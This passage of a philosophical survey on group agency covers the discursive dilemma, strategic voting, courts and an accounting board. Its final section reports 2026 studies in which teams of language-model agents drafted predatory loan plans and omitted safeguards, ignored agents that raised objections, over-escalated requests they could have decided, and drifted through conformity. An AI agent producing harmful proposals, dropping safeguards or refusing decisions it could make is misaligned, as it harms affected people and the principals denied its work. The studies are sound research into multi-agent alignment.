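List and Pettit reply that the court's belief explains the judges' acceptance and so cannot consist of that acceptance, but this is convincing only if the court has a belief before anyone accepts it. Suppose Judges A and B see the result of the vote, refuse to sign and let the case lapse. The court then never does anything that would lead an observer to attribute a belief in liability to it. By List and Pettit's own definition, a representation is something an agent processes and acts on, and the court has not acted on this one. Ordinarily, the judges' acceptance seems to come from the vote and their agreement to abide by it, and both are facts about the judges.

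List and Pettit also reply that no workable recipe derives a group's beliefs from facts about individuals. This reply is more persuasive for a large organization than for a court. A company's position on pollution may depend on an engineer who accepts a set of measurements, a lawyer who accepts an interpretation of the law, and managers who accept a budget, though none of them has considered the whole position. In another company, the same position may rest on a memorandum from the chief executive. Anyone who wanted to replace claims about what companies believe with claims about what their staff accept would have to say whose acceptance counts, and the answer would depend on how each company is organized.

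Sylvan argues that the claim that a group cannot be predicted from facts about its members is either false or uncontroversial. It is false of a court whose votes and procedure are public. If it means only that such predictions are often impractical, few people would deny it. Sylvan therefore has the stronger argument about the theorems, since the difficulty of writing a recipe for predicting a large company comes from its size and the variety of its arrangements. A company in which a single director decided every question would violate the theorems' conditions against dictatorship, yet its staff's beliefs and roles might be just as hard to disentangle.

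### What group agents would mean for individuals

List and Pettit are realists about group agents, but they hold that human beings are natural persons who remain whole agents whatever groups they join. The philosopher Carol Rovane argues that these positions do not fit together and that realism about groups should also change our view of individuals.

For Rovane, an agent is whatever deliberates from a single point of view, which means working out what would be best in light of a whole body of considerations. Rovane's example is a review of doctoral requirements by the philosophy department at Columbia University. Rovane favoured requiring only a dissertation, while colleagues wanted various combinations of foreign languages, logic, history and examinations. In the meeting, the members weighed all these considerations together, including ones that some of them would have ignored if deciding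 alone. Rovane concludes that the department was deliberating, and that the thinking each member contributed belonged to the department's point of view and not to the member's own.

A human life can therefore contain the thoughts of more than one agent. Rovane also applies this idea outside organizations. A teenager who moves between a traditional immigrant home and an elite New York school may deliberate from one point of view in the evening and another in the morning. On this account, people become single agents only by taking on projects, such as a career or a family, that give them reasons to deliberate as one agent over a whole life.

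The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a similar suggestion, that people contain several identities with voices of their own. List and Pettit dismiss it as almost comic, which is a weak reply. A better one is that people can reason from premises they do not share without becoming someone else. A lawyer does this for a client. The reasoning leads to real actions, such as filing a claim, and the lawyer remains answerable for it. A member of the department seems to be in much the same position.

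List and Pettit also stress that members can withdraw, as some scientists did when they left the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rovane objects that withdrawing may keep a person free of blame while the group carries on as before, and that no single member controls what the group does. These are good reasons to hold the group responsible as well as its members, but they do not show that a member's contributions were never the member's own.

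Rovane's account also seems to avoid the discursive dilemma, since the department pools its reasons instead of counting votes. This works as long as the members agree on what the pooled reasons support. The physicists of the Manhattan Project could often expect calculation and experiment to settle their disagreements. But philosophers may still disagree about how much a foreign language is worth after hearing every argument, and they will then also disagree about what is best from the department's point of view. If they vote on that question and others connected with it, their majority votes can be inconsistent, as the judges' were.

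### Does a group agent have to be coherent?

List and Pettit, Flanagan and Rovane all treat coherence as part of what makes an individual a rational agent, despite their many disagreements. Wach (2026), in *Internally conflicted group agents*, challenges the demand that group agents be coherent, arguing that a group can hold conflicting sets of norms for a long time and still be an agent. For example, a corporation may publish guidelines on equality while its informal habits work against them. Wach thinks the structure of states, corporations and charities produces such conflicts, so a theory that requires coherence excludes the groups that shape political and economic life.

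Wach develops an idea from Rachar's *A Pathology of Group Agency*. Both build on List and Pettit's notion that a group can "program" for an outcome, that is, arrange things so that some member will very probably bring it about. List and Pettit illustrate this with a flask of boiling water. One particular molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. A group programs explicitly when it brings about what it has decided on. Rachar argues that a group can also program implicitly for conduct it has never endorsed, through the people it recruits, the places where they meet and the attitudes it encourages.

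Rachar's example is the Proud Boys, a far-right organization whose leader disavowed the Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville three months before it took place in 2017. People from the group attended anyway, and a court later convicted an associate of one of its chapters for his part in an assault there. Members also attended other white supremacist rallies. Rachar compares their conduct with Sigmund Freud's story about knocking over his inkpot after his sister said it was the one thing that spoiled his desk. Freud suspected that he had wanted her to buy him a new one. A single lapse does little damage, but Rachar calls a regular pattern of them a pathology that undermines the group's agency, because every agent is subject to a standard of rational unity.

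Wach accepts that implicit programming occurs but denies that it is a breakdown of agency. In another talk, Wach (2026) traces the demand for a unified point of view to List and Pettit and to Stephanie Collins. Wach argues that their accounts cannot explain how groups keep acting when the interference comes from inside, or who is then responsible.

It is unclear how far this conflicts with List and Pettit. If coherence is a standard for agents and not a description of them, a corporation with two conflicting sets of norms can still be an agent that falls short of the standard. Critics who call it hypocritical seem to assume this, since they would not call a crowd hypocritical because some people in it cheered and others booed. An observer can also sometimes remove the contradiction by attributing fewer attitudes to the group. If the corporation's managers always follow the habits and never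 the guidelines, the observer will predict its behavior best by assuming that it does not aim at equality and publishes the guidelines for show.

Wach's challenge is most serious for a corporation that acts on both sets of norms. If its personnel office enforces the guidelines in some departments while other departments quietly reward managers for ignoring them, no single set of goals predicts how the corporation will handle a given promotion. But its conduct on pay, contracts and new products may still be quite predictable, so it is hard to deny that it is an agent at all.

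Whether such a group lacks definite attitudes depends partly on what representations are. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that instrumentalists, who hold that having beliefs and goals is being interpretable as having them, must require coherence, but that realists about representation need not. If the corporation's goals are whatever would make sense of its behaviour, then contradictory behaviour leaves it without definite goals on that matter. If its goals are internal states that guide behaviour, such as the policies its offices store and consult, it can have two that conflict. Shea adds that coherence is still practically useful, because an agent that does not trade off its goals in a fairly stable way undermines its own efforts, however good it is at finding the best means to each goal at any given moment.

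This practical reason supports a weaker requirement than the argument from the theorems does. A group needs enough stability to avoid undoing its own work, and how much it needs depends on how closely its activities are connected. A university whose departments follow contradictory policies on lecture recording can carry on for decades, while a firm that promises the same machine to two customers will soon be in trouble. If this much coherence is enough for agency, a group that votes on every proposition separately and sometimes contradicts itself may still be an agent. The theorems would still explain why such a group keeps running into conflicts, but not why it must develop a mind of its own.

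## Strategic voting and evidence from courts and boards

The impossibility theorems describe members who report their views honestly to a group that applies a fixed rule. List and Pettit's argument that groups need minds of their own starts from the same case, since a group has to correct a contradiction only when its members' sincere votes produce one. But members may vote for what they want instead of what they believe, and a group may choose members who agree with one another or leave its contradictions unresolved.

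### Lying about a premise

Suppose the three judges of the contract case use premise-based voting. Judge A thinks there was a valid contract but no breach, and so wants the court to clear the defendant. If everyone votes sincerely, majorities of two to one find that there was a valid contract and that it was breached, so the defendant loses. If A reports that the contract was invalid, only Judge C still supports its validity, and the defendant wins. A has lied about one premise to get the verdict A believes is right. Judge B could do the same by denying the breach.

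Neither judge needs to know how the others will vote. Dietrich and List point out that in a similar case, a university committee's decision on tenure, a member who rejects the conclusion and cares only about that never does worse by voting against both premises than by voting honestly, and sometimes does better. If A and B both vote this way, the court finds neither a contract nor a breach, although a majority of its judges believes there was a contract and a majority believes there was a breach. A and B would have no reason to vote dishonestly if the court voted directly on liability.

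Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a rule from the incentive to do so. A rule is manipulable if, for some profile, a member who disagrees with the group's judgment on a proposition could make it match their own by submitting a different judgment set. This depends only on the rule. Whether the member would want to do so depends on their motives, which cannot be inferred from their judgment set. The owner of an oil company may believe that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet and still want a committee to deny it, because the committee's finding will determine a tax.

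### Which rules are safe

Dietrich and List proved that a rule that works for every profile is safe from manipulation exactly when it satisfies independence and monotonicity.

One half of the proof is short. Suppose a rule has both properties and the group accepts a proposition that a member rejects. By independence, the member can affect the result only through their vote on that proposition, and they are already voting against it. By monotonicity, switching to a vote for it would not make the group reject it. The same reasoning applies if the group rejects something the member accepts.

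For the other half, suppose that a rule violates independence. Then the group accepts some proposition in one profile but not in another, although the votes on it are the same in both. If we turn the first profile into the second by replacing one member's judgment set at a time, the group's judgment on the proposition must change at some step. The member whose judgment set is replaced at that step takes the same view of the proposition in both profiles, so the group disagrees with them either before or after the change. In that case, they could have got their way by submitting their other judgment set. If a rule violates monotonicity, the opportunity for manipulation is more obvious, because in some profile a member can defeat a proposition by pretending to support it.

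Independence and monotonicity are also conditions in Nehring and Puppe's form of the canonical theorem, so a similar impossibility follows. On a path-connected agenda, only a dictatorship is safe from manipulation, gives complete and consistent judgments for every profile, and, for each proposition that is neither logically true nor logically false, accepts it under some profiles and not under others. Dietrich and List compare this to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s, under which dictatorship is the only method that always produces a winner and never rewards a dishonest ballot when an election has three or more possible winners.

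Groups that do not want a dictator can avoid the result in the same ways they avoid the canonical theorem, with the same drawbacks. For example, the court that requires unanimity on the contract, the breach and liability is safe from manipulation. So are groups that vote only on the conclusion, groups that require a large enough majority, and groups that can use majority voting because their members line up along one dimension.

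Premise-based voting can be manipulated, but in some groups no member has a reason to vote insincerely. Dietrich and List call a rule strategy-proof if, given what the members want, nobody ever gains by voting insincerely. Premise-based voting is strategy-proof for "reason-oriented" members, who care only about which premises the group accepts, because the group decides each premise by ordinary majority vote. For "outcome-oriented" members, who care only about the conclusion, it leads to the same verdict as conclusion-based voting once everyone votes in their own best interest. This poses a difficulty for Pettit's recommendation that groups let their reasons determine their conclusions, because outcome-oriented judges would vote for whichever reasons support the conclusion they want.

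### Moen's case against the group mind

Moen uses strategic voting to argue against the view that groups are agents in their own right. List and Pettit note that the same members can reach different judgments under different rules, and they take this as a sign of the group's autonomy. Moen replies that the difference disappears once members vote strategically. If all members are outcome-oriented, the group reaches the same result under premise-based, conclusion-based and distance-based rules. If all are reason-oriented, it reaches a different result, which is also the same under all three rules. The outcome therefore depends on what the members want rather than on the rule.

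Moen assumes that after conclusion-based voting, a court adjusts its findings on the premises to fit its verdict. Reason-oriented judges may then vote for a verdict they think is wrong. If A cares most about establishing the contract and B about establishing the breach, both vote for liability so that the court can uphold both findings. The first two rows of the table apply Moen's argument to the contract case, and the third adds a court with mixed motives.

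| What A and B care about | Verdict under premise-based voting | Verdict under conclusion-based voting |
|---|---|---|
| Both care about the verdict | Not liable | Not liable |
| A cares about establishing the contract, B about establishing the breach | Liable | Liable |
| A cares about the verdict, B about establishing the breach | Not liable | Liable |

In the third row, premise-based voting leads A to deny the contract. B sincerely denies it too, so the defendant wins. Under conclusion-based voting, B joins C in voting for liability, and the defendant loses. The judges have the same beliefs and motives under both rules, so here the verdict does depend on the rule. Moen considers mixed motives and shows that the court's judgments remain consistent, but they can still differ between rules.

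A more modest version of the argument survives this. Whatever the rule, one can explain the verdict by what each judge believed and wanted, given that rule. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) adds that whoever decides which propositions the group votes on can often choose an agenda that leads to the result they prefer. Moen appeals to Dennett's principle that we should attribute no more intelligence or rationality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. On that principle, if the members' beliefs, wishes and powers explain what the group does, there is no need to attribute a mind to the group as well. It may still be convenient to talk as if the group had one, as scholars of international relations do when they model a state as a single actor.

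Strategic voting does not, however, make it easier to infer a group's attitudes from its members' beliefs. When the judges vote honestly on the premises, the court's finding on the contract depends only on what they believe about the contract. When they vote strategically, it also depends on which verdict A wants, even though the court still decides the question by majority vote. Moen's argument is therefore an objection only to inferring a group mind from the failure of proposition-wise supervenience, not to the claim that it fails.

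### A party that denies what its members believe

Moen's other argument concerns prediction. Observers who take the intentional stance towards a group expect it to hold mostly true beliefs. In *Redundant Group Agency* (2019), Moen argues that strategic voting can make a group reject a plain fact that all its members accept. The later paper develops the example of a political party that uses premise-based voting to decide whether to support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The party will support the cuts if emissions cause global warming, cutting them would not harm the economy, and cutting them would not intolerably restrict liberty.

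| | Emissions cause warming? | Economy unharmed? | Liberty respected? | Support the cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority, if all are honest | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Honest votes on the premises would commit the party to the cuts. Members 2 and 3 care most about preventing this, so they vote against all three premises, and the party denies that emissions cause warming. An observer who expected the party to believe what the evidence plainly supports would be wrong. Moen argues that only the members' motives explain why the party departs from the evidence.

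Moen accepts the obvious reply that agents of every kind sometimes hold false beliefs, but thinks that groups have an extra source of error. For Dennett, a false belief in a rational agent needs a special explanation, such as misleading surroundings or information that was hard to obtain. Neither applies to the party, whose members all know the truth and withhold it.

A realist can add that people also deny evidence that would oblige them to do something unwelcome. Moen describes one such person, Linda, who rejects climate science because she wants to go on consuming as before. Moen distinguishes her from the party because nobody inside Linda knows the truth and conceals it. The two false beliefs therefore arise differently, but someone taking the intentional stance deliberately ignores inner workings, so the difference matters only if it makes the party harder to predict than Linda. It may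 well not, since an observer who knows that a party opposes emission cuts will not be surprised when it questions the science.

The example is also less natural than it looks. Member 3 sincerely thinks that the cuts would restrict liberty, so Member 2 can defeat the cuts with one false vote on liberty. Member 3 can likewise defeat them with one false vote on the economy. Denying that emissions cause warming has no effect unless both members do it, and is useful only as a safeguard in case they have misjudged the other votes. If denying a well-known fact embarrasses them even slightly, they will lie about the economy or liberty instead. Strategic voting is therefore more likely to distort a group's view of debatable questions than of obvious ones.

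List and Pettit themselves describe a simpler way for a group to reject what all its members believe. Each member expects the others to vote against a proposition and slightly prefers conforming to voting honestly, so they all vote against it, and nobody has a reason to change. To encourage sincerity, List and Pettit suggest either choosing a procedure that suits what the members care about or changing what they care about, for instance by creating an ethos in which people approve of honest voting. Moen answers that the first remedy leaves the members' preferences in control. The second works only if the members know one another's sincere views, want one another's approval, and approve of honesty, which is unlikely when most of them gain from voting insincerely.

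That objection probably applies to some groups more than others. A judge who lies about a contract may have to publish an opinion defending the lie to other lawyers, while a party member voting by secret ballot does not have to defend the vote to anyone. Moen shows that sincere voting needs an explanation, but does not show that it is rare.

### How often majorities contradict themselves

A group needs a way to correct majority judgments only if those judgments conflict often enough to matter. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities that a member accepts both *P* and *Q*, only *P*, and only *Q*. Suppose three members form their views independently and vote on *P*, *Q* and "*P* and *Q*". Their majority judgments are inconsistent exactly when the members hold these three views, one each. This has probability 6*abc*, since there are six ways to assign the views to the members. If each member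 is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent judgment sets, the probability is 6 × (1/4)³ = 6/64, or about 9.4 percent. For odd-sized groups, it approaches 25 percent as the group grows.

The table shows how the probability changes when opinion leans towards one of the four sets.

| Both premises | Only *P* | Only *Q* | Neither | 3 members | 5 members | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
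| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9.4% | 14.6% | Tends to 25% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 9.6% | 17.3% | Tends to 100% |
| 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 4.2% | 6.1% | Tends to 0 |
| 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.3% | 1.1% | Tends to 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 0.6% | 0.5% | Tends to 0 |

A strong lean towards any one view makes conflict rare, but a slight lean towards accepting both premises makes it more common. In the second row, 60 percent of people accept each premise but only 40 percent accept both. The larger the group, the more closely its votes tend to match these proportions, so a very large group is almost certain to accept both premises and reject their conjunction. As a group grows, the probability of conflict approaches 1 if each premise has more than half the support and the conjunction has less than half. It approaches 0 if either premise has less than half the support or the conjunction has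 more than half.

List proved several convergence results of this kind in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, giving conditions under which the probability of an inconsistency approaches 1 as the group grows and others under which it approaches 0. The published version, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), also covers the case where every way of dividing the members among the judgment sets is equally likely, counting only how many members hold each set. Three members can be divided among four sets in 20 ways, one of which produces the dilemma, so the probability falls from 9.4 to 5 percent. As the group grows, it approaches 12.5 percent instead of 25.

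List also draws on Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. Moderate competence does not protect a group from contradiction, however. Suppose both premises are true and each member has a 60 percent chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the other. A large group voting by majority will then almost certainly accept each premise but reject their conjunction, because only about 36 percent of members accept both. The problem disappears when individual accuracy exceeds about 71 percent, because more than half the members then accept both premises, or when either premise is false, because the majority then rejects it.

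Judges who sit together do not form their opinions independently, because they hear the same arguments and read one another's drafts. The best evidence about actual courts comes from the political scientist Matthew Hitt, who found 146 discursive dilemmas among US Supreme Court decisions from 1946 to 2010. That is a little more than two a year, for a court that decided roughly a hundred cases a year over most of the period. The true number may be higher, because Hitt looked for cases with certain warning signs, such as the lack of a majority opinion, and a later search found dilemmas he had missed.

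### How later judges read a divided court

When the Supreme Court's majorities conflict, other judges still have to apply its decision, and how they treat it is evidence of what they think the Court decided. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses this evidence to test whether the dilemma leads people to treat a court as having a mind of its own.

The study covers cases in which a majority of justices agreed on a rationale but divided over the premise that supported it. In *Tidewater*, for example, the five justices who upheld the law did so on two different grounds. The study assumes that if later judges credited the Court with a complete and rational set of attitudes, they should give the premise as much authority as the rationale. If they saw only a tally of the justices' opinions, they should give more weight to the rationale, which had a majority.

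Five of Hitt's 146 dilemmas had the required form. The researchers searched for more with OpenAI's o3 model and checked the results by hand, bringing the total to 16. They dropped two recent cases because the public database did not yet include the decisions citing them. For the remaining 14, OpenAI's GPT-5 model classified each later reference to a holding as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers ignored the neutral references and gave each holding an average score. They then compared the majority's rationale with the premise of the plurality (the larger group of justices behind the result) and with that of the concurring justices.

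| The majority's rationale compared with | Scored higher | Scored lower | Tied | Median difference | One-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plurality's premise | 9 cases | 3 cases | 2 cases | 0.034 | 0.04 |
| The concurring justices' premise | 11 cases | 2 cases | 1 case | 0.030 | 0.01 |

Later judges treated the rationale more favourably in both comparisons, but the differences are small. The rationale scored higher than both premises in 7 of the 14 cases. A joint test of whether it tends to score higher than both gave a *p*-value of 0.07, or 0.21 if ties counted against it. The largest gap between the rationale and the plurality's premise was in *Shady Grove v. Allstate*, where the plurality's premise scored 0.2 higher than the majority's rationale.

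*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* concludes that lawyers attribute to the Court what a majority of its members believe, and that the dilemma therefore gives no reason to believe in group minds. Its comparison of how often later judges approve premises and rationales has a weakness that more cases would not fix. Each premise implies the rationale, so a later judge who accepts either premise should also accept the rationale, but a judge who accepts the rationale may reject both premises. The rationale would therefore tend to attract more approval even if nobody cared how many justices had supported it. One could check this by making the same comparison in ordinary cases, where a majority backs both the premise and the rationale.

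Legal rules may also explain part of the result. According to Rich and Knowlton's *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* (2025), the Supreme Court has held that when no set of reasons commands a majority, the holding can be taken as the statements with which a majority of the judges clearly agree. A realist could regard that as the Court's own convention for what counts as its view. Judges who follow it will give less weight to minority premises, whatever they think about group minds.

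The study gives stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that lawyers do not assume the Court has resolved the contradiction in a dilemma by adopting a coherent set of reasons, as List and Pettit's standard requires. In every reported dilemma, lawyers have attributed to the Court the judgment that most justices preferred, even though a vote on the separate grounds might have gone the other way. Legal scholars also say that these decisions make confusing precedents. After *Tidewater*, some later courts followed the votes on the issues and others followed the outcome. This evidence holds whether or not the justices voted sincerely, because later judges have only the published votes to go on.

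Rich and Knowlton draw a different conclusion from the same practice. They think courts that publish separate opinions keep the votes on the issues as well as the vote on the outcome, and that both have legal effect. In *R. v. Parranto*, for example, the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada wrote four opinions, signed by four, two, two and one of them. Three opinions agreed on the result, and none had a majority. An ordinary group has to choose between its premises and its conclusion, but such a court can leave a question unsettled and still decide the case. Rich and Knowlton therefore think courts do not face the discursive dilemma in its usual form, but they still regard courts as group agents.

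They also stress that this is a matter of design. Italian courts do not publish their judges' disagreements, and the Supreme Court of India is mostly unanimous because its judges customarily defer to senior colleagues. A court whose judges publish separate opinions can tolerate contradictions because other courts and later cases will sort them out, but a company that has to sign a contract tomorrow must resolve them itself.

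### An accounting board at work

Courts suit the theory unusually well because they vote on connected questions and publish the results. *Accounting for groups* (Alexander and Morley, 2021) examines the International Accounting Standards Board, whose decisions are harder to see from outside. More than a hundred countries have adopted the board's financial reporting rules for companies. The study draws on interviews with 21 people between 2009 and 2016. Fourteen had worked for the board or its predecessor, and the rest included American and British standard-setters and members of professional groups that commented on the board's proposals.

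Alexander and Morley asked whether the board met the conditions of List and Pettit's theorem, and found that it broke all of them.

Universal domain failed because two people, one of whom also sat on the board, had chosen all 14 of its first members for their largely shared views. The members still split into two camps over "fair value" accounting, which records what a company owns and owes at current market prices. The split left little room for views in between. Polarization of this kind can protect a group from the dilemma. If the members form two blocs and everyone in a bloc votes alike on every question, the majority's judgments are those of the larger bloc, and so are consistent.

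The board contradicted itself anyway. It withdrew a proposed rule because the rule's definition of a liability conflicted with the board's conceptual framework, but it left in force a standard on financial instruments that used a very similar definition. Alexander and Morley attribute this to the difficulty of thinking through many pages of regulation. No aggregation rule would have prevented the contradiction, because it did not come from adding up votes.

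Anonymity failed because some members had far more influence than others. Supporters of fair value dominated the discussions through force of personality, helped by being native English speakers when many of their opponents were not. Some members also met the technical staff outside official channels, wrote passages for them to insert into proposals, or helped to hire staff who shared their views. These members influenced the agenda as well as the votes on it, which is the power that Moen emphasizes.

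Systematicity failed most strikingly under the board's predecessor. In 1995 the international organization of stock-market regulators gave it three years to produce a set of core standards. Without them, it would lose the regulators' endorsement and probably its authority. To save time, it copied most of a standard on financial instruments from its American counterpart and approved the standard with little discussion. The members voted for it to avoid these losses, and their opinions of its individual provisions hardly mattered.

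Alexander and Morley take these cases to show that a group can be explained through its members even when its judgments violate systematicity. The explanations refer only to individuals' beliefs, fears, personalities and bargains, though a model that records only the members' yes-or-no judgments omits most of these. They accept that nobody might have been able to predict the board's decisions from what its members were like separately, because people behave differently in company, but argue that such decisions may still be explicable afterwards. They compare this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules. No general method can determine in advance whether a given pattern will ever appear, but anyone can explain one that has appeared by running the game step by step.

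List and Pettit could accept most of this. They never claimed that every group meets the theorem's conditions, and they regard the autonomy of groups as a matter of what observers can practically know. An explanation that took years of interviews with insiders is little help to a company trying to predict what the board will require next year. A study of one board, based on interviewees whom earlier interviewees had recommended, also cannot show how groups generally work. But Alexander and Morley show that a group can violate systematicity for reasons unrelated to the discursive dilemma, so a violation alone is not evidence that the group has corrected its members' judgments as an agent would.

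The copied standard also complicates Moen's picture of insincere voting. The members approved rules they had barely examined because they wanted their organization to survive. An outsider who knew about the regulators' deadline and treated the organization as an agent that wanted to keep its authority could have predicted that it would produce a standard in time, without knowing who sat on it. The members' strategic votes made the group easier to predict as an agent because they were pursuing a goal that one would naturally attribute to the group. In Moen's party, the members' votes concealed what they knew, so an outsider who relied on the party's stated beliefs about the climate would have learned only what policy its members wanted.

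## Predicting an AI organization from its members

Alexander and Morley could not rerun any of the accounting board's decisions. Groups of AI agents are easier to study because a researcher can ask a member the same question both alone and in the group, copy a member any number of times, and read every message the members exchange.

In these experiments, an agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that the researcher has given a role, instructions and often tools. It need not meet List and Pettit's definition of an agent. An AI organization is a team of these agents, with or without people, that works on a common task in assigned roles. Developers train individual models to be aligned, meaning that they behave as the developer intends. In several experiments from 2026, teams of aligned models behaved differently from the same models on their own. Most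 of these differences have causes other than a discursive dilemma.

### Three causes of a gap

Suppose three AI agents replace the judges in the contract case. The court could find the defendant liable even though two of the three agents would have cleared the defendant if asked alone. This could happen for any of three reasons.

- **Aggregation.** The agents form their judgments separately and keep them, and a rule combines them. Under premise-based voting, the defendant loses although Judges A and B both reject liability.
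- **Influence.** The agents read one another's opinions before they vote. Judge A learns that the other two found a breach, changes its mind and now accepts liability, so the defendant loses by two votes to one. The final votes contain no contradiction, but they are not the votes that the agents would have cast at the start.
- **Division of labour.** One agent reads the contract and reports only that it is valid. Another reads the delivery records and reports only that the goods came late. A third applies the law to the two reports. The contract contains a clause that excuses late delivery, but nobody asked the first agent about it. Any agent that had read the whole file would have cleared the defendant.

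The impossibility theorems cover only aggregation, not how members change their judgments. They do not apply when no member judges the whole case or when the group votes on a single question.

Predicting the group requires different information in each case. With aggregation, the aggregation rule and the members' whole judgment sets are enough, as set-wise supervenience implies. With influence, we need to know how each member would respond to what the others write. With division of labour, we need to know who receives which part of the task and what they pass on.

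### Dividing the work

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with a single agent running the same model. In each of the 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with ethical standards. Ten tasks, each modelled on a major enforcement action by a US federal agency, asked a consultancy of agents for a business proposal. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coding agents.

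Shen and colleagues gave the lone agent a fair amount of help. In the consultancy tasks, it received the list of roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion among them before writing. In the programming tasks, it could take more steps than a team member. Another model graded the proposals for business value and for agreement with the published principles of Anthropic, which made the main models in the study. For the programs, the researchers measured results directly, such as the share of misinformation that a news recommender showed its readers.

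With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than lone agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. One client was a bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that the lone agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. It got these scores because it refused to target the most profitable borrowers and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. It planned to find customers in low-income areas and offer them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing.

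Lone agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but about 78 percent of the ethics gap remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also rated the teams' work less ethical, at 0.38 on average against 0.72 for lone agents.

The transcripts suggest that division of labour was the main cause. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, contributed to a proposal without considering whom it might harm, whereas a lone agent saw the whole problem. When building the news recommender, lone agents mostly combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational keywords, but the teams almost always left the safeguards out.

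The transcripts also show a failure of communication. Some agents raised ethical objections, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that wrote the proposal heard mainly from those willing to continue. Influence doesn't explain this, because the objectors had not changed their minds. The theorems don't explain it either, because they concern what a rule can do once it has everyone's judgments, and here the objectors' judgments were left out.

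The gap varies by model and task. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the drop in ethics scores from working as a team shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a task about which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In the news task it stayed at 0.14, although the newer model behaved better both alone and in teams. Two OpenAI models mostly showed no gap, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Who reported to whom mattered less than the model, and did not strongly affect the gap across 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents.

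These results show that a model's good conduct on a whole task does not guarantee good conduct by a team that divides the task among its members. The comparison is with an agent outside the team, so it does not show whether a team overrode its members' judgments of the final proposal.

*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) came closer to separating the causes. It tested eight models on 2,400 requests drawn from reports of aviation accidents, emergencies and similar incidents. For each request, the agent had to cooperate, refuse or escalate the decision to a higher authority. An agent over-escalates if it escalates a request that it should have granted or refused itself. The figures are averages over the eight models.

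| Set-up | Over-escalation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides | 3.79% | 59.13% |
| One specialist considers policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight, and a final agent decides | 15.75% | 59.93% |
| Three specialists consider one of these each and may discuss them, and a final agent decides | 28.27% | 55.48% |

Division of labour cannot explain the whole rise, because about half of it appears in the second row, where one specialist still considers everything. Just spelling out the three concerns and passing them to another agent seems to have made the final decision more cautious. The averages also combine very different results from individual models. Over-escalation rose from 7 to 56 percent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B never over-escalated in any set-up.

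The specialists' influence on one another had little effect on over-escalation. In tests on three models, removing the round in which specialists read one another's views changed the over-escalation rate by at most three percentage points. Removing the oversight specialist had a larger effect, cutting the rate from 42 to 23 percent with Microsoft's Phi-4.

The final agent also gave the specialists' recommendations unequal weight. When one specialist disagreed with the other two, Mistral Small followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8 percent of the time, but a lone recommendation to cooperate only 0.2 percent of the time. With most models, a simple majority vote among the specialists would have escalated less than the final agent did. The final agent aggregated in a loose sense, because it turned several recommendations into one decision. But each specialist had a different job, so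 they did not produce the profile of judgments on the same connected questions that the theorems require. The arrangement resembles List and Pettit's distributed premise-based procedure, except that the specialists' findings did not bind the final agent.

### Members that follow one another

Interaction can change a group's behaviour even if every member is a copy of the same model and does the same job. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had pairs of agents choose simultaneously between two words. The agents gained points if they chose the same word and lost a smaller number if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and then met another random partner. Agents were rewarded only for matching their partner, but the whole population nearly always settled on one word.

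Flint and colleagues tested 11 word pairs with four models, comparing the word that a population of each model settled on with the word that a single agent tended to choose before any interaction. Interaction could magnify a preference, create one among neutral agents, or overturn one. For example, a lone Llama 3.1 agent tended to choose "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more settled on "gay". All four models had nearly the same initial tendency between "her" and "his", but the populations of two models settled on "her" and those of the other two settled on "his".

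Larger populations were more predictable. Beyond a certain size, the same word won every time, though that size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues could simulate populations this large because they had recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory. An observer could have predicted the winning word by knowing how the agents respond to experience, but would often have been wrong knowing only their first choices. In this study, "misalignment" means that a group departs from its members' initial leanings, which may be harmless.

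De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how agents respond to a majority. In groups of 50, they repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked which of two opinions it wanted to support. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as globalism and nationalism. For almost all combinations, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion fitted the formula

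*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

In this formula, *m* is the share of the group that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second, *h* is the model's own bias, and *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh traces an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

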